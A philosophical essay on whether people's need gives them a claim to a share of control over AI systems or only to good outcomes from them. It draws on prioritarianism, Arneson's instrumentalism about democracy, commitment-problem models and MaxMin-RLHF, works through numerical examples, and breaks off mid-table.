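# Does need give people a claim to control AI, or only to good outcomes from it?

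## Need, priority and the difference between benefiting from AI and controlling it

Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with who should get what. On many views within it, the worst-off (the people whose lives go least well, by whatever measure of well-being is in use) have the strongest claim to help. One could easily infer that they should therefore have a share of control over the AI systems that will shape their lives. A *share of control* is a person's power to affect what those systems are directed to do, for example by a vote, a veto or ownership with voting rights.

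That argument lacks a step. On these views, if a person is badly off, it follows that her condition should improve, but not that she should decide how. A patient in intensive care has a stronger claim on the hospital's doctors than anyone in the waiting room, but she has no claim to run the hospital. She has an *outcome claim*, a claim to end up in a good condition whoever decides how to bring it about. Getting from an outcome claim to a share of control takes a further premise, and the possible premises differ a good deal. One might think, for instance, that people without control will end up with bad service, or that having no control is already a way of being badly off.

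People can benefit from any institution without controlling it, since charities, ministries and firms all make decisions for people who have no vote in them. This matters more with AI because the goals of one powerful system could determine outcomes for a very large number of people, most of whom had no part in choosing those goals. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked which principles developers should encode in AI, and also "who has the right to make these decisions". A good answer to the first question need not answer the second. He also distinguished an AI agent that does what a person intends from one that does what is good for that person. An agent that reliably did what was good for a poor farmer, but never took instructions from her, would satisfy her claim to good outcomes and give her no share of control.

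Gabriel proposed looking for fair ways to choose principles for AI, because people disagree so widely about morality that no one can load the true theory into a machine and expect others to accept it. If this kind of fairness requires giving people a say, it does so because they disagree. That reason applies to the rich as much as to the poor, so it cannot show that need gives people a claim to control AI.

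### What counts as a need

A *need* here means something a person must have to avoid serious harm, as distinct from something she merely wants. Philosophers have had to argue for this distinction because people use the word for almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* contrasts "Mary needs a hat", which invites the question "what for?" and has an informative answer (to avoid sunburn), with "The baby needs its diaper changed", which does not invite the question. The political theorist Brian Barry held that every need is like Mary's and is only as important as the end it serves.

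The philosopher David Wiggins rejected this by distinguishing two senses of "need". In the *instrumental* sense, the purpose can be almost anything, as when an arsonist needs a match. In the *categorical* sense, the meaning of the word fixes the purpose, because a need is something human beings must have to avoid harm. Wiggins, whose papers on the subject include *An Idea we Cannot do Without* (2006), gave most moral weight to what he called vital needs. A need is vital when going without would cause grave harm, the need is hard to alter, and almost nothing else would do instead. How far needs extend beyond food and water is also disputed. David Braybrooke has drawn up a list of needs, as have Len Doyal and Ian Gough.

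Harry Frankfurt asked why needs should outrank desires, and his answer is also based on harm. Some needs depend on a desire that the person could give up, and refusing her what she needs then does her no harm of the relevant kind. Other needs depend on a desire she cannot give up, such as an addiction, or on no desire at all, as with a sick person's need for medicine. Refusing her in these cases does harm her, which gives her claim its special force. But in *Necessity and desire* (2012), an essay from his 1988 collection, Frankfurt pointed out that it often makes good sense for a person to give up something she needs, even badly, for something she only wants.

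Wiggins's distinction between instrumental and categorical needs applies to control over AI. "The poor need a say over AI" might be an instrumental claim that they need a say in order to get food, medicine and income from it. Barry's point then holds, and they would no longer need a say if a system delivered those things anyway. Or it might be a categorical claim that having no say is itself a serious harm. The instrumental claim has to be supported with evidence about what happens to people who lack power, and the categorical claim with an argument about what a human life requires.

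The exact definition of need also matters. On Wiggins's account, as Colton (2023) reconstructs it in *To Have a Need*, a person needs a thing only if she has it in every realistic future in which she escapes harm. Colton objects with the case of someone who wakes in the desert at sunset, wearing shorts and a T-shirt, with a dangerously cold night coming. A large campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy to drive to safety would each save her. None of these is present in every future in which she survives, so on Wiggins's account she needs none of them. She needs only something very general, such as "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety". Colton proposes instead that a person needs a thing if, measured against a certain minimum standard, her life would go worse without it than with it.

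The same tests apply if a vote, a guaranteed income and a well-directed AI system replace the fire, the clothes and the buggy. If any one of the three would keep a poor person from harm, then on Wiggins's test she does not need a vote in particular. On Colton's test she does need one if she would in fact be worse off without it, and she stops needing it once the income or the system is securely in place. Security matters because Colton extends the analysis to risk, since people need seatbelts and vaccinations even though many of them would come to no harm without either. Someone whom an AI system serves well today could likewise need a vote in case it stops serving her well.

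Fletcher is more sceptical of the language of need. *Needing and Necessity* compares "Hillary needs water" with "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" and argues that "needs" has the same meaning in both. Like "must", it expresses what some standard requires. If the standard is avoiding harm, then harm is what matters morally and need is not fundamental. Accepting this loses little, since we can ask instead which harms come from missing out on the benefits of AI and which, if any, come from having no control over it.

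People outside philosophy seem to distinguish needs from wants. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, describes a 1984 experiment in which Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked respondents to divide a shipment of grapefruit and avocados between two people. In one version, the recipients got different amounts of vitamins from the fruits, and respondents overwhelmingly chose the division that gave both the same amount of vitamins. In the other version, the numbers were the same but stood for pleasure. Answers varied more, and the most popular division was the one with the greatest total, which gave one recipient twice as much pleasure as the other. Miller adds that respondents in other studies do not give needs absolute priority and will trade them off against large gains in efficiency.

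This is decent evidence that ordinary people accept need as a basis for claims to outcomes. It provides no evidence about control, because the respondents, not the two people who were to eat the fruit, decided how to divide it.

### How the priority view and the sufficiency view rank outcomes

The idea that the worst-off come first has a more exact form, and with it one can check whether control comes in anywhere. The *priority view*, or prioritarianism, is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula. Let w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ be the lifetime well-being of each person in an outcome. A utilitarian ranks outcomes by the plain sum of these numbers. A prioritarian ranks them by

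f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ),

where f always rises but rises less and less steeply (it is strictly increasing and strictly concave). With the natural logarithm as f, lifting someone from 10 to 11 adds about 0.095 to the sum, and lifting someone from 90 to 91 adds about 0.011. The gain in well-being is the same and it counts more than eight times as much for the person at 10.

The Pigou-Dalton axiom separates the priority ranking from the utilitarian one. Under this axiom, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the second gains exactly what the first loses, the gap between them shrinks, and nobody else is affected. The priority view satisfies the axiom for every permitted f. A utilitarian is indifferent to the transfer because total well-being does not change.

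How much priority the worse-off get depends on how sharply f curves, which the priority view leaves open. Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture brought the view to prominence, illustrated it with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent must choose between moving to the city, where a sick child can get treatment, and moving to the suburb, which suits a healthy child better. In Parfit's numbers, the city gives the healthy child 20 and the sick child 10, and the suburb gives them 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30. A prioritarian can favour the city, but only if f is steep enough at the bottom. With the logarithm, the suburb is still better, while with f(w) = −1/w the city is narrowly better. The sick child's greater need bears on where the family should live, but the parent decides, and the case makes sense without giving either child a vote.

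On the *sufficiency view*, or sufficientarianism, what matters most is that everyone has enough. The Encyclopedia's version ranks outcomes in two rounds. The first round caps each person's well-being at the threshold for having enough, applies a concave function to it and adds up the results, so gains above the threshold count for nothing. If two outcomes tie, the second round adds up well-being above the threshold, treating anyone below it as if she were exactly on it. Any gain to a person below the threshold, however small, therefore outranks any gain to people who already have enough.

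Both formulas use only a list of well-being numbers, so neither has a term for who makes the decisions. Both also satisfy an axiom called Pareto Indifference, under which two outcomes are equally good if every person is equally well off in both. If each person in a village has the same health, income and overall well-being under an AI system the villagers vote on as under one they cannot influence, the two outcomes rank equally.

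Both views are compatible with giving people control. Having no say over her own life might lower a person's well-being, in which case control matters as a part of well-being. A prioritarian may also believe in more than the ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says explicitly that other moral factors, such as constraints on how one may treat people, could help determine which choices are right. So someone can hold the priority view and also believe that everyone has a right to vote on what powerful AI does, though she cannot derive that right from the priority view alone.

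### Beneficiary weight, control and income

People who say that AI should be "for everyone" might mean any of three things. One is *beneficiary weight*, which is how much a person's well-being counts in the goal an AI system pursues, whether or not she has any say. If a system maximises a·f(w₁) + b·f(w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are two people's levels of well-being, their beneficiary weights are a and b. Beneficiary weight is different from priority. Even when a and b are equal, a gain to the worse-off person adds more to the total, because f is steeper at lower levels of well-being.

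A share of control over AI is different from being among those it aims to benefit. Both are different from income without a vote, such as a yearly payment out of the system's earnings. A person can easily have one of these without the others. A baby has great weight in her parents' plans and no control over them. A sighted director of a charity for blind people helps to control it without being among those it exists to help. Someone who owns non-voting shares in a company draws income from it but cannot direct it, and the company may not aim at her well-being. Her income gives her control over her own purchases, but other people still decide what the company does and whether she is paid next year.

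### A worked example

Suppose person A has 10 units of well-being and person B has 90. An AI system will produce 100 more, which can be divided between them in any proportion, and neither loses what they already have.

Under equal control, A and B each direct half of the new output and spend it on themselves, so A ends at 60 and B at 140. Now suppose that neither directs the system, and that it follows the priority view, with the same f and the same weight for both. By that standard, each unit does the most good if it goes to A, until 80 units have brought A level with B at 90. The remaining 20 are then split evenly. A has received 90 units and B 10, and both end at 100.

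| Arrangement | A's control over the system | A receives | A ends at | B ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each directs half the output and spends it on themselves | Half | 50 | 60 | 140 |
| The system follows the priority view with equal weights | None | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| A gets half the output as income without a vote, B the rest | None | 50 | 60 | 140 |
| The system gives A's well-being no weight | None | 0 | 10 | 190 |

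Equal control can therefore give the needy less than a system that favours them and gives them no control. This result does not depend on the choice of f. Going from 60 and 140 to 100 and 100 moves 40 units from B to A and narrows the gap between them, so by Pigou-Dalton it is an improvement on every version of the priority view. A would have to control nine tenths of the output to do as well by spending on herself.

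How the two arrangements compare on need depends on how much counts as enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of a need-based claim as a claim to the amount a person is short. A woman who requires 2,000 kilocalories a day and has 1,500 has a claim to 500 more. If 80 units are enough, A, who has 10, has a claim to 70 more. Equal control gives her 50 of those and leaves her 20 short, while B has 60 more than enough. But if 50 units are enough, both people have enough under either arrangement, the totals are equal at 200, and the sufficiency view ranks the two arrangements equally.

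A also ends at 60 in the income row, although she has no vote there. The figures in that row are identical to those under equal control, so anyone who thinks the two situations differ in a morally important way must be relying on something that is not in the table.

The favourable result for A also depends on what the system aims at. A utilitarian system with equal weights would rank all the rows equally, including the one that leaves A at 10, because the total is always 200. (If the units were money, and money did more for A than for B, a utilitarian system would favour her as well.) The result also requires that A's weight not be too far below B's. With the logarithm as f, the total is divided in proportion to the weights, so A does better than under equal control only if her weight is more than three sevenths of B's, or about 43 per cent. With a square root, which bends less sharply, she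 needs about 65 per cent. If her weight were a quarter of B's under the logarithm, she would end at 40 and would have done better under equal control.

Other assumptions could fail too. B might be generous and spend 40 of B's 50 units on A, in which case equal control would also bring both to 100. Or the system might misjudge what A lacks and buy her the wrong things. If that wasted more than four ninths of the value of her 90 units, she would end up below the 60 she could have reached by spending 50 units herself.

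### Four positions on need and control

In the example, whether being worst off gives A a claim to a share of control depends on which premise should connect the two, and there are four main positions on what that premise is.

Need may support a claim only to outcomes, a position close to that of the philosopher Richard Arneson. In that case, A should have the arrangement that takes her to 100, whether or not it gives her a vote. Alternatively, people in need may have to hold influence for their needs to be met reliably, because whoever sets A's weight in the system's goal can later lower it. A third view is that power should rise with a person's *stake*, meaning how much a decision changes the satisfaction of her interests, so A should have more votes than B on decisions that affect A more. Finally, some control may itself be a human need, in which case a person with no say over the system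 still lacks something she needs, however many of the 100 units she receives.

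## The view that need supports a claim to outcomes only

On the view that need supports a claim to outcomes only, a need is a shortfall in a person's condition, and she has a claim to whatever would make it up. Control over an institution does not make up a shortfall of food or medicine, although it may lead to something that does. A person in need therefore has a claim to control only as a means, and she loses that claim once something else would meet her need equally well.

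Anyone who thinks that control is itself a need will reject the third step, but for food, shelter and medicine it looks sound.

A woman whose kidneys have failed has a claim to dialysis, a transplant, or anything else that would clean her blood. A seat on the hospital's board would not do that. If the board had been closing dialysis units, a seat might help her keep one open, so she would have a reason to want the seat. But she would have the same reason to want a lawsuit or favorable news coverage, and the reason would go away after a successful transplant. The seat would also give her power over the cancer and maternity wards, whose patients have needs of their own.

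A patient keeps one kind of control even when her treatment is excellent, because she may refuse it. Her need cannot be the source of this right, since a healthy man has the same right to refuse a flu vaccination. The right also covers only her own body. An equivalent right over AI would let a person turn down a system's help, but would give her no say in what the system does for anyone else.

### Arneson's case that only results justify power

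Some philosophers defend a similar position about governments, called *instrumentalism* about democracy. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the purely instrumental account*, held that when a democratic government is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, took his principle from a character in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, who declares that things belong to the people who are good for them. On this principle, aristocrats have no right by birth to rule, and citizens have none to an equal say. People have a right to political power only so far as giving it to them produces the best consequences overall.

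The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* reconstructs the argument from the premise that political power involves some people exercising power over others. On this argument, only protecting a person's interests or rights can justify someone else's power over them, so only the quality of the resulting decisions can justify any way of distributing political power.

The premise about justification applies to the poor as much as to the rich. A vote on what a powerful AI system does gives the voter a little power over everyone the system affects. If a poor farmer votes to send its output to irrigation and her side wins, less goes to someone else's clinic. She cannot justify that power by her own need because, under the premise, power over people must benefit them to be justified. The premise is a weaker objection to someone who only directs a fixed share of the output to herself,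 as A did under equal control in the worked example, though someone would still have to justify the size of the share.

Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, illustrates his position with an example of five strangers stuck high on a mountain. The slope is so steep that they must rope themselves together and follow one plan. Three are experienced climbers who have guided people to safety before, and two have never climbed. The two propose an equal vote, since the decisions affect all five equally. The three refuse and get their way because they are stronger. Arneson sides with the three because he holds that no one may insist on a say that makes the decisions worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

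He then varies the case to check whether the danger obscured a weaker right to a say. He still finds no such right when the slope is gentler and the snow is soft, so that the worst mistakes mean broken bones or an extra night in the cold. He also finds none when the mountain is so tall that the five spend their whole lives descending it. He uses this last version to answer the worry that people should put up with command only in emergencies.

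Arneson calls this an illustration, not an argument, and it illustrates only why competence matters. All five want to get down alive, so the climbers have no reason to lead the two novices badly. Suppose the climbers could make themselves safer by sending the novices first over doubtful snow. The novices would then have good reason to want a veto, even though they would know no more about climbing. A veto might now produce better results, so an instrumentalist can accept this. But the example settles little about AI, because the people in charge of it may want different things from the people in need.

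Instrumentalism does not give experts a right to rule either. Arneson considers a group of selfless people who know every important political truth, and points out that a society might still do better by giving everyone a vote, even if its laws were worse, because voting can spread public spirit and willingness to cooperate. The same reasoning would count against a company that claimed control over an AI system because it had built the system or understood it best. It would have to show that people do better with the company in charge than under any feasible alternative.

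Arneson describes himself as "for democracy, on instrumental grounds", and he accepts that democracies have a much better record than dictatorships of protecting civil and personal freedoms. He also sees a serious problem with giving extra votes to the knowledgeable, as John Stuart Mill proposed. A test could pick out people who know about public affairs and reason well about means, but they could use those skills for bad ends, and nobody knows how to design a test for good values. An instrumentalist of this kind could well favour giving people in need a vote on decisions about AI. She would do so because of what she expected the votes to achieve, and would drop them if something else achieved more.

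Critics doubt that anyone can say what counts as a good result before people have voted on it. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* describes instrumentalists as assuming that there is an ideal outcome and that they can identify it independently of the democratic process. This assumption is easier to defend for need than for most political aims, because people can know that a starving child needs food without holding an election. It is harder to defend when people disagree about how much is enough, or about how to weigh one person's pain against another's schooling.

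Another objection appeals to equality. People are biased and fallible judges of one another's interests. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, they also have a fundamental interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals, and while they disagree about how to arrange their shared life, they can see this only if each has an equal say. If this is right, A has a claim to a vote on what AI does, but B, who is well off, has the same claim.

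### Building priority for the worst-off into an AI system's goal

A government that served the worst-off without giving them votes would need rulers with the right values. Arneson imagines a ruling party committed to the principles of John Rawls, whose *difference principle* requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The party enacts all of Rawls's principles except the right to vote. Arneson admits that empowering a party with a particular view of justice had a horrible record under the Bolsheviks, and that a regime with a weak grip on power might need severe repression to survive.

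Developers could try to build concern for the worst-off into an AI system's goal. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* applies Rawls's difference principle to AI and recommends that every inequality AI affects, including who acquires a position of power, be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Taken alone, this would distribute control by its results, so a single company could control a system if the least advantaged gained most from that arrangement. But Rawls counted the right to vote among the basic liberties, which have strict priority over the difference principle.

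Researchers have tried a related rule in training language models. Developers often adapt these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which responses they prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards responses with a high predicted reward. If everyone's comparisons go into one reward model, it can learn the majority's preferences and miss those of a small group.

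Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argued that RLHF with a single reward model cannot align a language model with diverse preferences. They proposed to learn a separate reward model for each group, and then to choose the language model π that maximises

minᵤ Fᵤ(π) − β·KL(π, π₀).

Fᵤ(π) is the average reward that group u's reward model gives to π's responses, and "min" selects the group with the lowest average. KL measures how much π differs from a reference model π₀, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The idea comes from the *egalitarian rule* in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Under that rule, a society should maximise the utility of the person who has the least.

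Suppose 90 per cent of users belong to one group and 10 per cent to another, and ignore the penalty for drift. Model X scores 0.9 with the large group and 0.2 with the small one, while model Y scores 0.7 and 0.6. The average over all users is 0.83 for X and 0.69 for Y, so a developer who maximises the average picks X. A developer who follows the max-min rule compares each model's lowest group score, 0.2 for X and 0.6 for Y, and picks Y.

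Max-min is more extreme than the priority view. In Parfit's case of the two children, it always favours the city, where the sick child has 10 instead of 9, even if the suburb would give the healthy child 1,000. It also ranks two outcomes equally if they are the same for the worst-off, even if everyone else is better off in one of them. A refinement called *leximin*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses alongside the priority view, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on.

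Later work has kept the objective and looked for better ways to pursue it. *MPO (2025)* compares max-min training with an older method that uses a weighted combination of several rewards, and shows that max-min generalises it, because taking the minimum is the same as taking a weighted average with all the weight on the lowest reward. The group doing worst at any moment therefore has all the beneficiary weight. *MPO* also reports that both methods have notable practical limitations, and proposes a post-processing framework for mixing diverse preferences.

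The groups have a little influence in this kind of training because their comparisons shape the reward models, but the developers have much more. The developers decide who belongs to which group and whether to use max-min at all. They must also put the groups' rewards on a common scale, which cannot be derived from the data. Comparisons between pairs of responses show which one a group prefers, but not whether that group is worse served overall than another. The developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group's reward, and moving it can shift priority from one group to another.

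The "worst-off" in the formula are also not necessarily in need, because the term refers to the people whose preferences the model satisfies least. A wealthy group with unusual tastes in poetry would get priority over a hungry group that liked the model's answers. To favour people in need, developers would have to decide how to measure well-being and use that measure instead of the preference scores.

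There is some evidence that people would choose a goal of this kind under fair conditions. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants in total, based on a thought experiment from Rawls. People behind a *veil of ignorance* choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy, so they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves. Participants behind the veil were more likely than those who knew their position to choose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and to endorse such principles on reflection. Greater attention to fairness, rather than political orientation or attitudes to risk, drove the difference.

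The finding about risk does not fit well with the idea that people behind the veil favour the worst-off only because they fear being among them. If that were their only reason, their choices would reveal little about what they think is fair.

The experiments support a claim to outcomes but leave open whether need also supports a claim to control, because the principles concern only whom an AI system should help most. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using the veil to select principles to govern real AI systems, which would give the participants a say. But the participants' need can't be the reason they get that say, because the veil hides from them how well off they will be, and the method doesn't require any of them to be poor.

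### What abundance does to the claim

AI might greatly increase the amount there is to share. In the earlier example, A has 10 units and B has 90. If the threshold for having enough is 50, A is 40 units short. Making up her shortfall takes 40 per cent of the system's output if it produces 100 units, and 4 per cent if it produces 1,000.

On the sufficiency view, A's need gives her no claim to the other 960 units. All of them could go to B, which would leave A at 50 and B at 1,050. The standard version ranks this outcome equal to one where each has 550, since the totals are the same. A variant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *prioritarianism with a lexical threshold*, also gives priority to the worse-off person when both have enough, so it ranks the equal split higher.

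On the priority view, A's claim never runs out while she is still worse off than B. If f is the logarithm, one more unit counts 21 times as much for A at 50 as for B at 1,050. The best division gives A 540 of the 1,000 units and B 460, which brings both to 550.

The 4 per cent also depends on the threshold staying fixed. Some people think that having enough depends partly on what others have. Suppose enough means half the average. When output is 100, the average is 100 and the threshold is 50, as before. When output is 1,000, the average is 550, the threshold rises to 275, and A is 265 short.

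| Output | A's claim if enough is always 50 | A's claim if enough is half the average | What A receives on the priority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 (40%) | 40 (40%) | 90 (90%) |
| 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 265 (26.5%) | 540 (54%) |
| 10,000 | 40 (0.4%) | 2,515 (about 25%) | 5,040 (about 50%) |

With a fixed threshold, then, growth soon leaves nearly all of the output outside A's claim. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining 96 per cent goes into telescopes, luxury housing or weapons, and need does not help determine who should decide. Anyone who thinks the poor should share in those decisions has to give another reason. Equality might be one, and another is the risk that whoever controls the 960 units will stop handing over the 40.

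Under a relative threshold or the priority view, A's claim stays large however much the system produces, but it is still only a claim to receive things.

### Infants, animals and others who cannot exercise control

An infant needs food and protection as much as anyone, but she cannot vote, use a veto or manage a block of shares. The same is true of some people with severe cognitive disabilities, of animals and of people who do not exist yet. If need alone supported a claim to control, an infant would have one of the strongest claims to control, which she cannot use. It makes more sense to say that she has a claim to be fed and kept safe.

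One reply is that other people can hold her share for her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power should be proportional to people's stakes. They derive this from a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes, and add a requirement of respect and autonomy, that people should represent themselves whenever possible. Where someone is not fully competent, they would give her power in proportion to her competence and give the rest of her share to a *trustee*, who exercises influence on her behalf.

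Brighouse and Fleurbaey are cautious about deciding who needs a trustee. They hold that any measure of competence must be publicly defensible, and that everyone above a certain threshold counts as equally competent. Age is an acceptable measure for children because most of them mature at similar ages, so waiting carries no stigma. Excluding adults with cognitive disabilities does carry a stigma, and they accept it only for people who cannot assess and advance their own interests. They suspect that modern societies are too paternalistic towards the many who can. So a disability does not by itself mean that a person cannot exercise control.

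It is less clear who the trustees should be. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would choose whoever is most likely to take correct account of the person's interests. In daily life that may well be a parent, but they doubt that parents are especially good judges of a child's long-term political interests. On the main political issues they would divide the representation of children equally among the whole electorate, and they think the case for this is even stronger with future generations. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *What Is Voting For?*, propose instead that parents vote on behalf of their minor children. They are answering two election-law scholars, Joseph Fishkin and Nicholas Stephanopoulos. All four agree that the present treatment of children is wrong in principle, but they disagree about whether parents are the right people to represent them.

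These proposals differ a great deal in practice. If parents received one extra vote per child, a couple with three young children would have five votes instead of two. If the children's share went equally to every voter, no voter would gain power relative to another. The child would then have only the hope that all voters will keep her in mind, which adds little to counting her well-being in the decision.

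Even when a trustee has real extra power, the person in need probably has none. An adult who hires a lawyer keeps control, because she can instruct and dismiss him. A sixteen-year-old can at least tell her parents how she wants them to vote, and argue with them if they refuse. An infant, a cow or someone who will be born in 2150 can do none of these things. If a trustee votes on their behalf about what an AI system should do, they are represented, but the share of control belongs to the trustee.

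Brighouse and Fleurbaey come close to accepting this view. When discussing trustees, they agree with Arneson that a right to power over others is a right to act as a "steward" of their interests. They would also choose a trustee by results, selecting whoever will probably serve the person best.

Under that test, an AI system that understood infants' interests better than any human and acted on them more faithfully would be the appropriate trustee, so it would hold the infants' share of control over itself. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must want trustees to be independent as well as accurate. Independence is valuable because a trustee outside the system could notice that it was giving infants too little weight and use a veto to stop it. But the veto would exist to protect infants from harm, so even an independent trustee would serve their claim to good outcomes.

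The case of infants shows that a being can have claims based on need without being able to exercise control. It does not settle the matter for a poor adult, who can exercise control, because need and competence together might support a claim that need alone does not. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's account, adults should represent themselves because their autonomy deserves respect. A's need may increase her stake in a decision about AI, but B's autonomy deserves the same respect, and he would keep his right to speak for himself no matter how rich he became.

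## The view that people in need must hold influence to be served reliably

Arneson would give a poor person a vote on what AI does only if the vote improved the results. Many people accept his test and think her vote would pass it, because those in power sooner or later neglect anyone who cannot influence them. This is an *instrumental argument* for control. Its supporters accept that A, in the worked example, has a claim to end up at 100 and no separate claim to a vote, but they deny that she can rely on reaching 100 while someone else directs the system alone.

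### Mill and Christiano on self-protection

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), held that a person's rights and interests are secure only when she is able to stand up for them and in the habit of doing so. He thought this was true even under well-meaning rulers. The working classes had no direct part in British government, and Mill thought members of Parliament wished them well, made real financial sacrifices for them and were, if anything, too lavish. But he doubted that any member ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". On strikes, nearly every leading member was certain that the employers were right. Mill thought Parliament ignored the workers' view, which he said was sometimes as close to the truth as the employers', though he did not claim it was usually closer.

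Rulers may fail people in need because they don't know what those people need, and better information could help with that. But they may also know and prefer to keep the money, in which case better information wouldn't help.

Mill also argued that a society prospers more when more people put their energies into improving it. This argument would be weaker if machines did most of the work. His historical evidence is also thin, because it cannot show how the poor fare once they have a say. He compared the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, and Switzerland, Holland and England with the monarchies around them, but he admitted that the free states had given freedom to only part of their people.

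In *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy* (2011), Thomas Christiano argued that people have a human right to democracy because democracies reliably protect other urgent rights, such as freedom from torture, arbitrary killing and arbitrary detention. Hallal sets out the evidence in *Some Problems with an Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy*. States that score as more democratic on the Polity IV scale commit fewer and milder abuses, as measured by the Political Terror Scale. The correlation holds when researchers account for other variables. Protection also improves only some time after a country becomes democratic, which Christiano took as a sign that democracy produces the protection and not the reverse. He explained this much as Mill did, by arguing that people in a democracy can openly oppose the authorities when they object to what they do.

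Hallal points out that democracy does not guarantee these rights, since the UN's Human Rights Committee found that the Netherlands had arbitrarily detained a solicitor. Democracy is not strictly necessary for them either, since Singapore protects them to a high standard without counting as a democracy on Polity IV, and Oman arguably does too. Christiano conceded both points and claimed only that democracies do better than the alternatives. His defenders add that rights in a country like Singapore are not secure, because the government could withdraw them at will. Hallal answers that being able to violate rights is different from having violated them.

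Hallal is right about the present. If A receives 90 units this year from a system she cannot influence, she has what she needs this year. But she also has reason to care about next year, so she still needs protection in case the system stops meeting her needs.

Hallal also objects that the argument proves too much. If people have a right to whatever system protects them best, then they have a right to one version of democracy, down to its institutional details, and no country may choose another. For AI, the argument would give A a claim to whichever arrangement protects her best, which might be a court or a regulator instead of a vote, and an instrumentalist can accept that.

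Even someone who rejects Christiano's conclusion might think that the poor are owed a say. In *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?*, Cohen denies that there is such a right but believes that justice requires democracy, because he sees human rights as only some of the rights that justice supports. A bigger difficulty is that Christiano's evidence concerns violence by the state, and people whose government would never torture them may still have no clinic within a day's walk.

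### Promises that the powerful have reason to break

A *commitment problem* arises when someone who makes a promise will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, used the idea to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poor people, who could be expected to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that handing over money while keeping power would not have satisfied the poor, who knew that payments now did not guarantee any payments once the threat of revolution had passed.

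In their model, a rich minority starts with all the political power, and the poor majority can revolt. A revolution always succeeds but destroys capital. In most years it would leave nothing worth having, so the poor do not attempt it. Each year, however, there is a probability q that enough would survive to make a revolution worthwhile. In such a year, the rich can pay the poor a transfer or give them the vote, which is assumed to be permanent. The poor then decide whether to revolt.

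Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of people are poor and earn 10 a year each, while the rest earn 160 each. Taxes cannot go above 20 per cent, because people would then move their capital into production that the state cannot tax. Average income is 40, so a 20 per cent tax pays everyone 8. A poor person pays 2 in tax and ends up with 16. A revolution that destroyed 74 per cent of the capital would permanently leave each poor person with 13 a year. Everyone values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's.

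If the poor have the vote, they set the tax at 20 per cent and get 16 every year. Since 16 is more than 13, they do not revolt. Without the vote, they get 16 in dangerous years and only 10 in safe ones, because the elite has no reason to pay when it is not afraid. Seen from a dangerous year, that prospect is worth the same as a steady income of

16 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 6.

If 60 per cent of years are dangerous, this comes to 13.84, so transfers are enough to prevent a revolt. If only 5 per cent are dangerous, it comes to 10.87, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. The elite therefore gives up power when the threat is rare. A frequent threat makes the promise of transfers credible, since the elite will soon be afraid again. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without extending the vote,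 while Britain and France extended it.

Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the paper in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). The two cases above hold up when worked through directly. At 5 per cent, even poor people who expected to get the vote at the next crisis would value waiting at only about 12.5 a year, still less than 13.

The same problem can stop reforms that would leave everyone better off. In its explanation of the economics prize for Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes how inefficient institutions persist because nobody believes an elite that promises to improve them. With AI, a company might need A's support at first, perhaps because her town has to approve a data centre, and promise her 90 units a year in return. Once the system is running, the company no longer needs her approval. If A foresees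 this, she may refuse a deal that would have been good for both.

In the model, if revolt is never worthwhile for the poor, the elite gives them neither money nor votes. A's need for a vote gives B no reason to grant her one. The model therefore supports the claim that a vote would protect A, but it gives little reason to expect that she will get one.

### How reliable a promise would have to be

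Suppose A can choose between two arrangements. She can direct half of the system's output, which is certain to bring her 50 units, or she can accept a promise of 90 units from a system she cannot influence. If the controller breaks the promise, she gets nothing and stays at 10. Let p be the probability that the controller keeps it. With the natural logarithm as f, the promise is better for A if

p·ln 100 + (1 − p)·ln 10 > ln 60,

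which simplifies to p > ln 6 / ln 10, or about 0.78.

That calculation counts only A. Under equal control, A ends with 60 units and B with 140. If the controller keeps the promise, both end with 100. If the controller breaks it, A ends with 10 and B with 190. When we add both people's scores, the promise does better than equal control only if p is above about 0.895. This threshold is higher than the one for A alone because B has 40 fewer units under a kept promise than under equal control, and the 50 extra units he gets from a broken promise add little to his score because he already has so much.

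The answer depends a good deal on how we score the outcomes:

| How the outcomes are scored | The promise is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| A's average well-being, with no extra priority | 0.56 |
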